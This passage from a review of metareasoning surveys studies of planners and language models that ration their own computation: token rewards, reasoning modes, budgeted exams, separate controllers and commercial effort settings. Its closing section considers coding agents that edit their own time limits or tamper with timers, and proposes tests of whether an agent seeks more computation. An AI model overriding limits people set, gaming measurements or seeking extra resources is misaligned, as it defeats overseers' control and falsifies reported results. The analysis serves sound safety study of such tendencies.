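The table compares the later planners on the four facts.

| Planner | What it represented about its computation | Learned or supplied | Who set the budget | Could an action change it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hay and colleagues (Go) | A bound on the value of another simulation | Formula supplied, results observed during play | Researchers set simulations per move | Stopping early left more for the next move |
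| Sezener and Dayan | How a simulation would change its estimates | Model supplied, estimates updated as it ran | Researchers set the number of simulations | No |
| Lin and colleagues | How much another round would lower its cost limits | Assumption supplied, recent progress observed | Researchers set the cost of thinking | In one test, moving made thinking cheaper |
| Callaway and colleagues | How computations would change its beliefs | Model supplied, weights learned | Researchers set a price or a time limit | No |
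| Sung and colleagues | How long planning each action would take | Learned from past runs | Researchers set a deadline | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Whether another update would improve a prediction | Learned in training | Researchers set a maximum of four updates | No |

All six programs represented how computation would affect their answers, and several learned part of this from experience. None needed to represent the machine it ran on or the people who set its budget. In the two cases where an action affected later computation, the planner did not value the action for that effect.

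These experiments can't show whether a planner would seek more computing power. Two planners could always make the same choices among computations and ordinary moves but differ in whether they would rent a server if they had a command for doing so. They would get identical results in every experiment described here, because none includes that command.

The wind grid could provide a real test with a few changes. At present, the planner can only compute or make the move its current plan recommends, so even a perfect metalevel could not take a detour to a cell where computing carries a smaller penalty. A researcher could let it make any move and add a cell off the usual route where the penalty for each round of computation is 1 instead of 10. If the detour takes two extra moves, each with a penalty of 11, it is worthwhile only for a planner that expects to compute for at least three more rounds.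 A planner that assumes it will never compute again would always ignore the cell. A planner that took the smaller penalty into account would visit the cell when it had enough computation left to do, and would stop visiting it if the researcher moved it too far away. The researcher would have to use distances and penalties that the planner had not met in training, because otherwise it might just have learned to take the detour.

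## Language models that ration their own reasoning

Large language models now decide how much to compute on a far wider range of problems than any of these planners. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes computation. A model that answers immediately has little computation to ration, but reasoning models, which developers have been releasing since 2024, first write out a chain of reasoning that can run from a few dozen tokens to many thousands. A longer chain often helps with a hard problem but is mostly wasted on an easy one, so the question of when to stop computing applies to these models too.

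Zhang (2026), in *Intelligence Under Time Constraints*, traces this work back to Russell and Wefald and adds the question of when to start. In an invented example, four passages of text arrive one after another, followed by a question about them that must be answered within half a second. Indexing everything in the passages takes 3.25 seconds of processor time, and the answer is always on time. Guessing the question in advance takes 1.75 seconds, but if the guess is wrong, the answer comes too late. If 60% of guesses are right, indexing is better. If only 2.75 seconds of processor time are available, indexing everything is no longer possible, and guessing is better.

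### A reward based on the value of computation

De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, turned the value of a computation into a reward for training. The reward for a chain of reasoning is

log p(y | x, z) − log p(y | x) − γ × (number of tokens in z)

where x is the question, y the correct answer, z the chain, and p the probability that the model gives to the answer. The first two terms measure how much the chain raises the probability of the correct answer, and γ is a penalty for each token. With γ at 0.1, the value they used, ten extra tokens lower the reward by 1. They are worthwhile only if they make the correct answer about 2.7 times as probable.

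In the original theory, a planner estimates the value of a computation before running it. The reward used to train the language model, however, depends on the finished chain of reasoning and the correct answer, so researchers can calculate it only during training. De Sabbata and colleagues had a model write four chains for each question, kept those with above-average rewards, and trained the original model to imitate them. They repeated this five times, with up to 4,096 questions on science, common sense, arithmetic and logic.

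Training compares each chain only with other chains for the same question. The term log p(y | x) is the same for all of them, so it doesn't affect which ones are kept. Training therefore doesn't directly compare reasoning with answering immediately, but favours the chains that give the most benefit for their length.

The experiments tested the method on two of Meta's Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. They compared it with STaR, an older method that keeps reasoning chains that lead to the right answer, whatever their length. The new reward cut the average output from 223 tokens to 171 for the smaller model and from 215 to 146 for the larger one. Accuracy was slightly higher than with STaR for both models, but the margins of error overlap.

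A model can save tokens by writing less about everything, without judging which questions need reasoning. De Sabbata and colleagues therefore separated the questions that the original model could answer without reasoning from those it could not. After training, the smaller model wrote 72 tokens on the easy questions and 145 on the hard ones. That is 50% fewer on the easy questions, compared with 34% fewer under STaR. For the larger model, the figure was 36% under both methods, so it had learned to write less but was no more selective than under STaR.

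The trained model doesn't have to contain an estimate of a computation's value. As with the mail sorter's fixed list of procedures, the calculation took place beforehand, and it left the model with a tendency to write more about some questions than others.

### Choosing how long to think before starting

Such a decision is easier to study if the model has to state it. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to begin every response with one of three words. NoThink means answering as quickly as possible, Short means reasoning briefly, and Long means reasoning at length. During training, an answer counted as wrong if it came after more than 1,024 tokens in NoThink or 3,000 in Short.

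A correct answer in Long earned 1 point, whatever its length. A correct answer of 256 tokens earned 1.25 points in NoThink and 1.18 in Short, and these rewards shrank as the response got longer. At that length, NoThink is a better choice than Long if its chance of success is more than 80% of Long's. To choose well, the model needs some forecast, based on the question alone, of how it would do in each mode.

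After training, the model's average response on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, fell from 4,796 tokens to 2,811, while its accuracy fell only from 79.6% to 78.2%. Kassenaar and colleagues also trained versions that always used the same mode. Judging by their results, a model that reasoned a fixed amount would have needed 27% more tokens to reach the same accuracy.

The model mostly chose NoThink for the easiest problems and Long for the hardest, although it never had access to the difficulty ratings. It used 76% fewer tokens than the original model on school arithmetic and 12% fewer on the AIME, a much harder American mathematics competition. The experiment covered three training runs of one small model, all on mathematics.

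An earlier trial with two modes failed. It used Countdown, a task in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Correct solutions took about 300 tokens at both levels of difficulty, and extra tokens did not help with the problems the model couldn't solve. So neither mode was better for any kind of problem, and the model settled on a single mode within 50 training steps.

In the failed trial, the labels also stopped indicating response length. Responses that the model labelled Short averaged about 1,000 tokens, the same as those it labelled Long. A model's label for how much it will think therefore may not predict how much it does. In the later experiment, the limits on NoThink and Short tied each label to what the model then did.

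### Dividing one budget among several questions

Choosing a mode is harder when several questions share a budget, because the tokens a model uses on one question are not available for the others. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics problems, with the points for each problem printed beside it. The models could work on the problems in any order, skip some or come back to them, but had a single token budget for the whole exam. The study tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two versions of DeepSeek-V4.

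The table shows how the number of tokens a model used on a problem correlated with three features of the problem. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect relationship, and 0 means none.

| Correlation of tokens used with | 5 problems | 10 problems | 20 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Points available | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

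The models mostly worked through the exam in order and had less of their token budget left for later problems. The open models did substantial work on 80% of the problems in the short exams but only 40% in the long ones. The models used more tokens on harder problems, but this relationship weakened as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues infer that the models kept working once they had started a hard problem, without having decided beforehand to use more tokens on it.

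The researchers also ran each problem separately with a limit of 40,960 tokens to see which ones each model could solve and how many tokens it used. When the exam had ten problems, the models did no better than chance at choosing the ones with the most points per token. About a third of their reasoning went to problems they had failed even in the separate runs.

The two DeepSeek models scored 16 to 19 points lower on average when the hardest problems came first and were worth the fewest points than when the easy, valuable problems came first. A model that chose its own order would have been much less affected.

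An instruction to plan the budget made the open models spread their work more evenly and cover 54% of the problems in the long exams instead of 40%, but it didn't make them favour valuable problems. In the long exams, all seven models scored lower, by 5 points on average, than when the researchers asked each question separately with a twentieth of the budget. Distraction from the other questions may explain some of that gap. In the five-problem exams, the models did slightly better when they divided the budget themselves than when it was divided equally.

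The prompt stated the total budget, but each model wrote a single chain for the whole exam and had to keep track of how many tokens it had used. Losing count could explain why the models ran out before the later problems, but not why they ignored the points, which were printed in the exam. None of the seven is among the strongest models of late 2026, so stronger models may do better.

Training can make models considerably better at rationing their reasoning. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave a model exams of three problems to answer in order. Before each problem, the model either predicted whether its solution would take fewer than 256 tokens, 256 to 512, or more than 512, or chose to skip the problem. To teach it this, they labelled the model's own solutions with their actual lengths, and labelled a problem "skip" if the model had failed it in every attempt. A second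 stage of training rewarded the model for each correct answer whose length matched the prediction.

All training in this second stage used a budget of 1,024 tokens. The table gives the average number of correct answers out of three, with that budget and with 512 tokens. In the "hard first" exams, the harder problems came earlier. The trained model has 1.5 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.2, which was not trained on these exams, has 685 billion.

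| Model | Mixed order, 1,024 tokens | Mixed order, 512 tokens | Hard first, 1,024 tokens | Hard first, 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Trained without predictions | 1.21 | 0.80 | 1.19 | 0.68 |
| Trained with predictions | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.12 | 0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.33 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.49 |

The model did slightly better without making predictions at the budget it was trained with, but predictions helped when that budget was halved. Similarly, the mail sorter's stored running times were useful only when conditions changed.

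The model predicted the length category of its solution correctly 87% to 92% of the time. But the reward required the prediction and the solution to match, so the model could also adjust its solution to fit the prediction. The decision to skip a problem is better evidence of knowledge about its own competence, because the training examples came from this model's own failures. However, the problems came from three sources of very different difficulty, so the model may have learned to recognise AIME problems and skip them.

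### Control by a separate component

In *MetaCtrl*, Wen, Han and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to control a separate reasoning model, which they left unchanged. The reasoner pauses at the ends of paragraphs while the controller reads the question and the reasoning so far. The controller then either lets the reasoner continue or prompts it to be more concise, to keep only the necessary steps, or to finish. In training, a correct solution earned 1 point, plus up to 0.5 for being shorter than other correct solutions to the same problem, and an incorrect solution lost 1 point regardless of length.

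On four mathematics and science benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter reasoner wrote 47% fewer tokens under this controller, and its average accuracy rose from 53.3% to 59.0%. The controller had trained only with that reasoner, but it also worked with others. Qwen3-14B wrote 54% fewer tokens on a similar set of benchmarks, and its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 74.1%. A 32-billion-parameter reasoner wrote 46% fewer tokens with almost no change in accuracy. These token counts exclude the controller's own computation, but Wen and colleagues also report shorter total running times on the same amount of GPU memory.

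Much stronger models without training as controllers did worse in that role than the small trained controller, so being good at solving problems is evidently not enough to judge when more computation will help. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna as the controller, the 7-billion-parameter reasoner solved 30% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 50% with no controller and 56.7% with the trained one. On MATH-500, Luna often shortened the reasoning on difficult problems. The small controller did the same before training, asking for more concise reasoning 87% of the time on the hardest problems in that set. After training, it let the reasoner continue 77% of the time on those problems.

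In *Thinking Before Thinking*, Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) tested a controller on longer tasks that can take hundreds of language model calls. In their Meta-Reasoning Agent, "workers" do the task and a controller decides what they should do next. In each cycle, the controller updates a short summary of progress, lists possible next steps, judges which is worth its share of the remaining budget, and gives the chosen work to the workers. It makes this judgement by prompting a language model, without explicitly calculating expected value.

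They compared the Meta-Reasoning Agent with direct control, an agent that had the same workers but chose each step in a single call after reading the full history of the run. The benchmarks were 30 olympiad-style proofs, 120 coloured-grid puzzles (ARC-AGI-2), 507 problems that need many steps of reasoning (LongCoT-mini), and 200 tasks of rebuilding a program from its documentation and behaviour (ProgramBench). Both agents had a budget of 100 calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench. Each cell shows the percentage score with direct control, then with the Meta-Reasoning Agent.

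| Model | Proofs | ARC-AGI-2 | LongCoT-mini | ProgramBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7, 91.3 | 77.5, 84.2 | 53.5, 62.7 | 46.9, 48.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3, 94.6 | 75.8, 79.2 | 64.7, 65.1 | 63.7, 71.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.0, 80.2 | 77.5, 80.0 | 65.3, 66.5 | 65.3, 67.2 |

The Meta-Reasoning Agent scored higher in all 12 comparisons, although several differences are small enough to be due to chance. With a smaller budget it sometimes did worse. On ProgramBench, using Opus 4.8 with 400 calls, the agent scored 56.6% against 62.7% for direct control, probably because the controller's calls took up too much of the budget. It also did worse than direct control on LongCoT-mini's chess problems, where a sample of runs suggested that further reasoning had led it to abandon correct answers.

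Some of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage may come from making more calls. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200-call allowance, whereas the agent used 89% to 101%, depending on the model. But more calls alone were not enough. With Opus 4.8, direct control gained only 2.6 points when a larger allowance let it roughly double its calls, from 376 to 768.

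The benchmarks had no penalty for calls, so the system gained nothing by stopping before its limit. Its heavy use of the allowance is therefore not evidence of a general tendency to use more computation.

Dahal and colleagues also measured how well the system could judge its own work, by recording each worker's stated confidence in its answer and the controller's verdict on the same answer. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on the proofs, the controller ranked a correct proof above an incorrect one 88% of the time. The workers' confidence did so only 55% of the time, which is close to chance. The same model did both jobs, so the difference must come from the role, the instructions or the information available. The gap was smaller with the other two models, and it almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on LongCoT-mini.

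### What the two arrangements reveal about competence

A model that controls its own reasoning can use information that never appears in its text, and each decision takes only a few tokens. But the models trained by Kassenaar and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues decide how to ration their reasoning before starting a problem, so they can't adjust to what they discover while working on it. A separate controller can revise its decision as the work develops. Researchers can also read its decisions, or attach it to another reasoner without retraining the controller or the reasoner. However, running a separate controller requires additional computation.

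The experiments with internal control come closer to showing that a model has knowledge of its own competence, because the model forecasts work it is about to do. The forecasts may still only reflect how hard a problem is for anyone. A researcher could check by comparing one model's forecasts with the results of another model of similar strength. If the forecasts predicted both models' successes equally well, they would contain nothing specific to the model that made them.

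MetaCtrl's success with unfamiliar reasoners suggests that its controller has learned to recognise when a line of reasoning has already reached its conclusion, whichever model produced it. This fits Russell and Wefald's modest view of metalevel knowledge.

The Meta-Reasoning Agent is harder to classify. Its controller evaluates work from separate calls to the same model, but the design doesn't require it to represent that fact. The system as a whole still assesses its own answers, and with Gemini its assessments are much better than those of the workers that produced the answers.

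These experiments concern two of the three things a system might represent about itself: how its results vary with computing time and what it is good at. None of them required a model to represent the third, that it is a machine someone can switch off or upgrade.

### Effort settings and visible budgets

Customers of commercial systems choose roughly how much reasoning to pay for. Anthropic's *adaptive thinking*, a documentation page for its Claude models, lists five levels of effort. At the lowest, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks. At "high", the default, it almost always reasons before answering, and at "max" it always reasons, with no limit on depth. Docker, whose software can run agents built on other companies' models, lists six levels for OpenAI's GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max".

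The effort setting affects tool use as well as the chain of reasoning. Anthropic says that at lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer calls to outside tools and to combine several operations into one call. It also says that in the Claude app, lower effort uses less of a subscriber's usage limit on each task.

A person or the customer's software chooses the effort level, which resembles the penalty c that the theory subtracts for each computation. The level affects how much the model reasons in general but doesn't fix the number of tokens for a particular question, so the model still has to determine which questions need more reasoning.

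Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a second control, for agents that work through long tasks. The developer gives Claude a token budget that covers its reasoning, tool calls, tool results and output. Claude sees a running countdown and uses it to set priorities and finish in an orderly way, for example by summarising what it has found so far. The documentation lists the feature as a beta for Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.7.

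With a countdown, a model doesn't have to count its own tokens, as the models in Fan and colleagues' exams did. The countdown doesn't help it decide which parts of a task are worth the most. Anthropic also describes the budget as advisory, so staying within it depends partly on the model, whereas a limit enforced by the surrounding software would hold however the model behaved.

The countdown shows the model how much of its computation allowance is left, information that few of the earlier planners had. The developer supplies this number for one task. It doesn't include anything about the hardware or how to obtain a larger allowance.

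### When an agent can change its own limit

In the exam experiments and the tests of the Meta-Reasoning Agent, the researchers' software enforced the budget, and the models had no command for raising it. Coding agents in ordinary use can have more freedom. For example, an agent that runs experiments might be able to edit the file that sets the experiments' time limit, or the code that measures how fast a program runs.

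Editing a time limit would have a different effect from editing a timer. If an experiment needs three hours and the limit is two, raising the limit gives the agent another hour of computation. Changing a timer so that a slow program appears fast improves the score without giving the agent more computation, so it would be evidence of cheating on a measurement, not of an interest in resources.

The agent might also raise the limit just as a shortcut. It needs the extra hour to finish the task, and editing the file may be easier than making the experiment run faster. To take this shortcut, the agent only has to represent that the limit is about to stop the experiment and that the file sets the limit, without valuing computing time for any later purpose. The edit would still matter for safety, because the agent would have overridden a control that people set.

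Evidence of a lasting interest would have to come from cases where extra time doesn't help with the current task. One sign would be an agent that raised the limit even though its experiment would finish in an hour. A stricter test would offer the agent twice as much time on its next ten tasks in return for a lower score on this one. If its instructions and training rewarded only the current task, an agent looking for shortcuts would refuse. An agent that repeatedly accepted, across different kinds of task, would be giving up part of the score it was trained to achieve to get more computation later.
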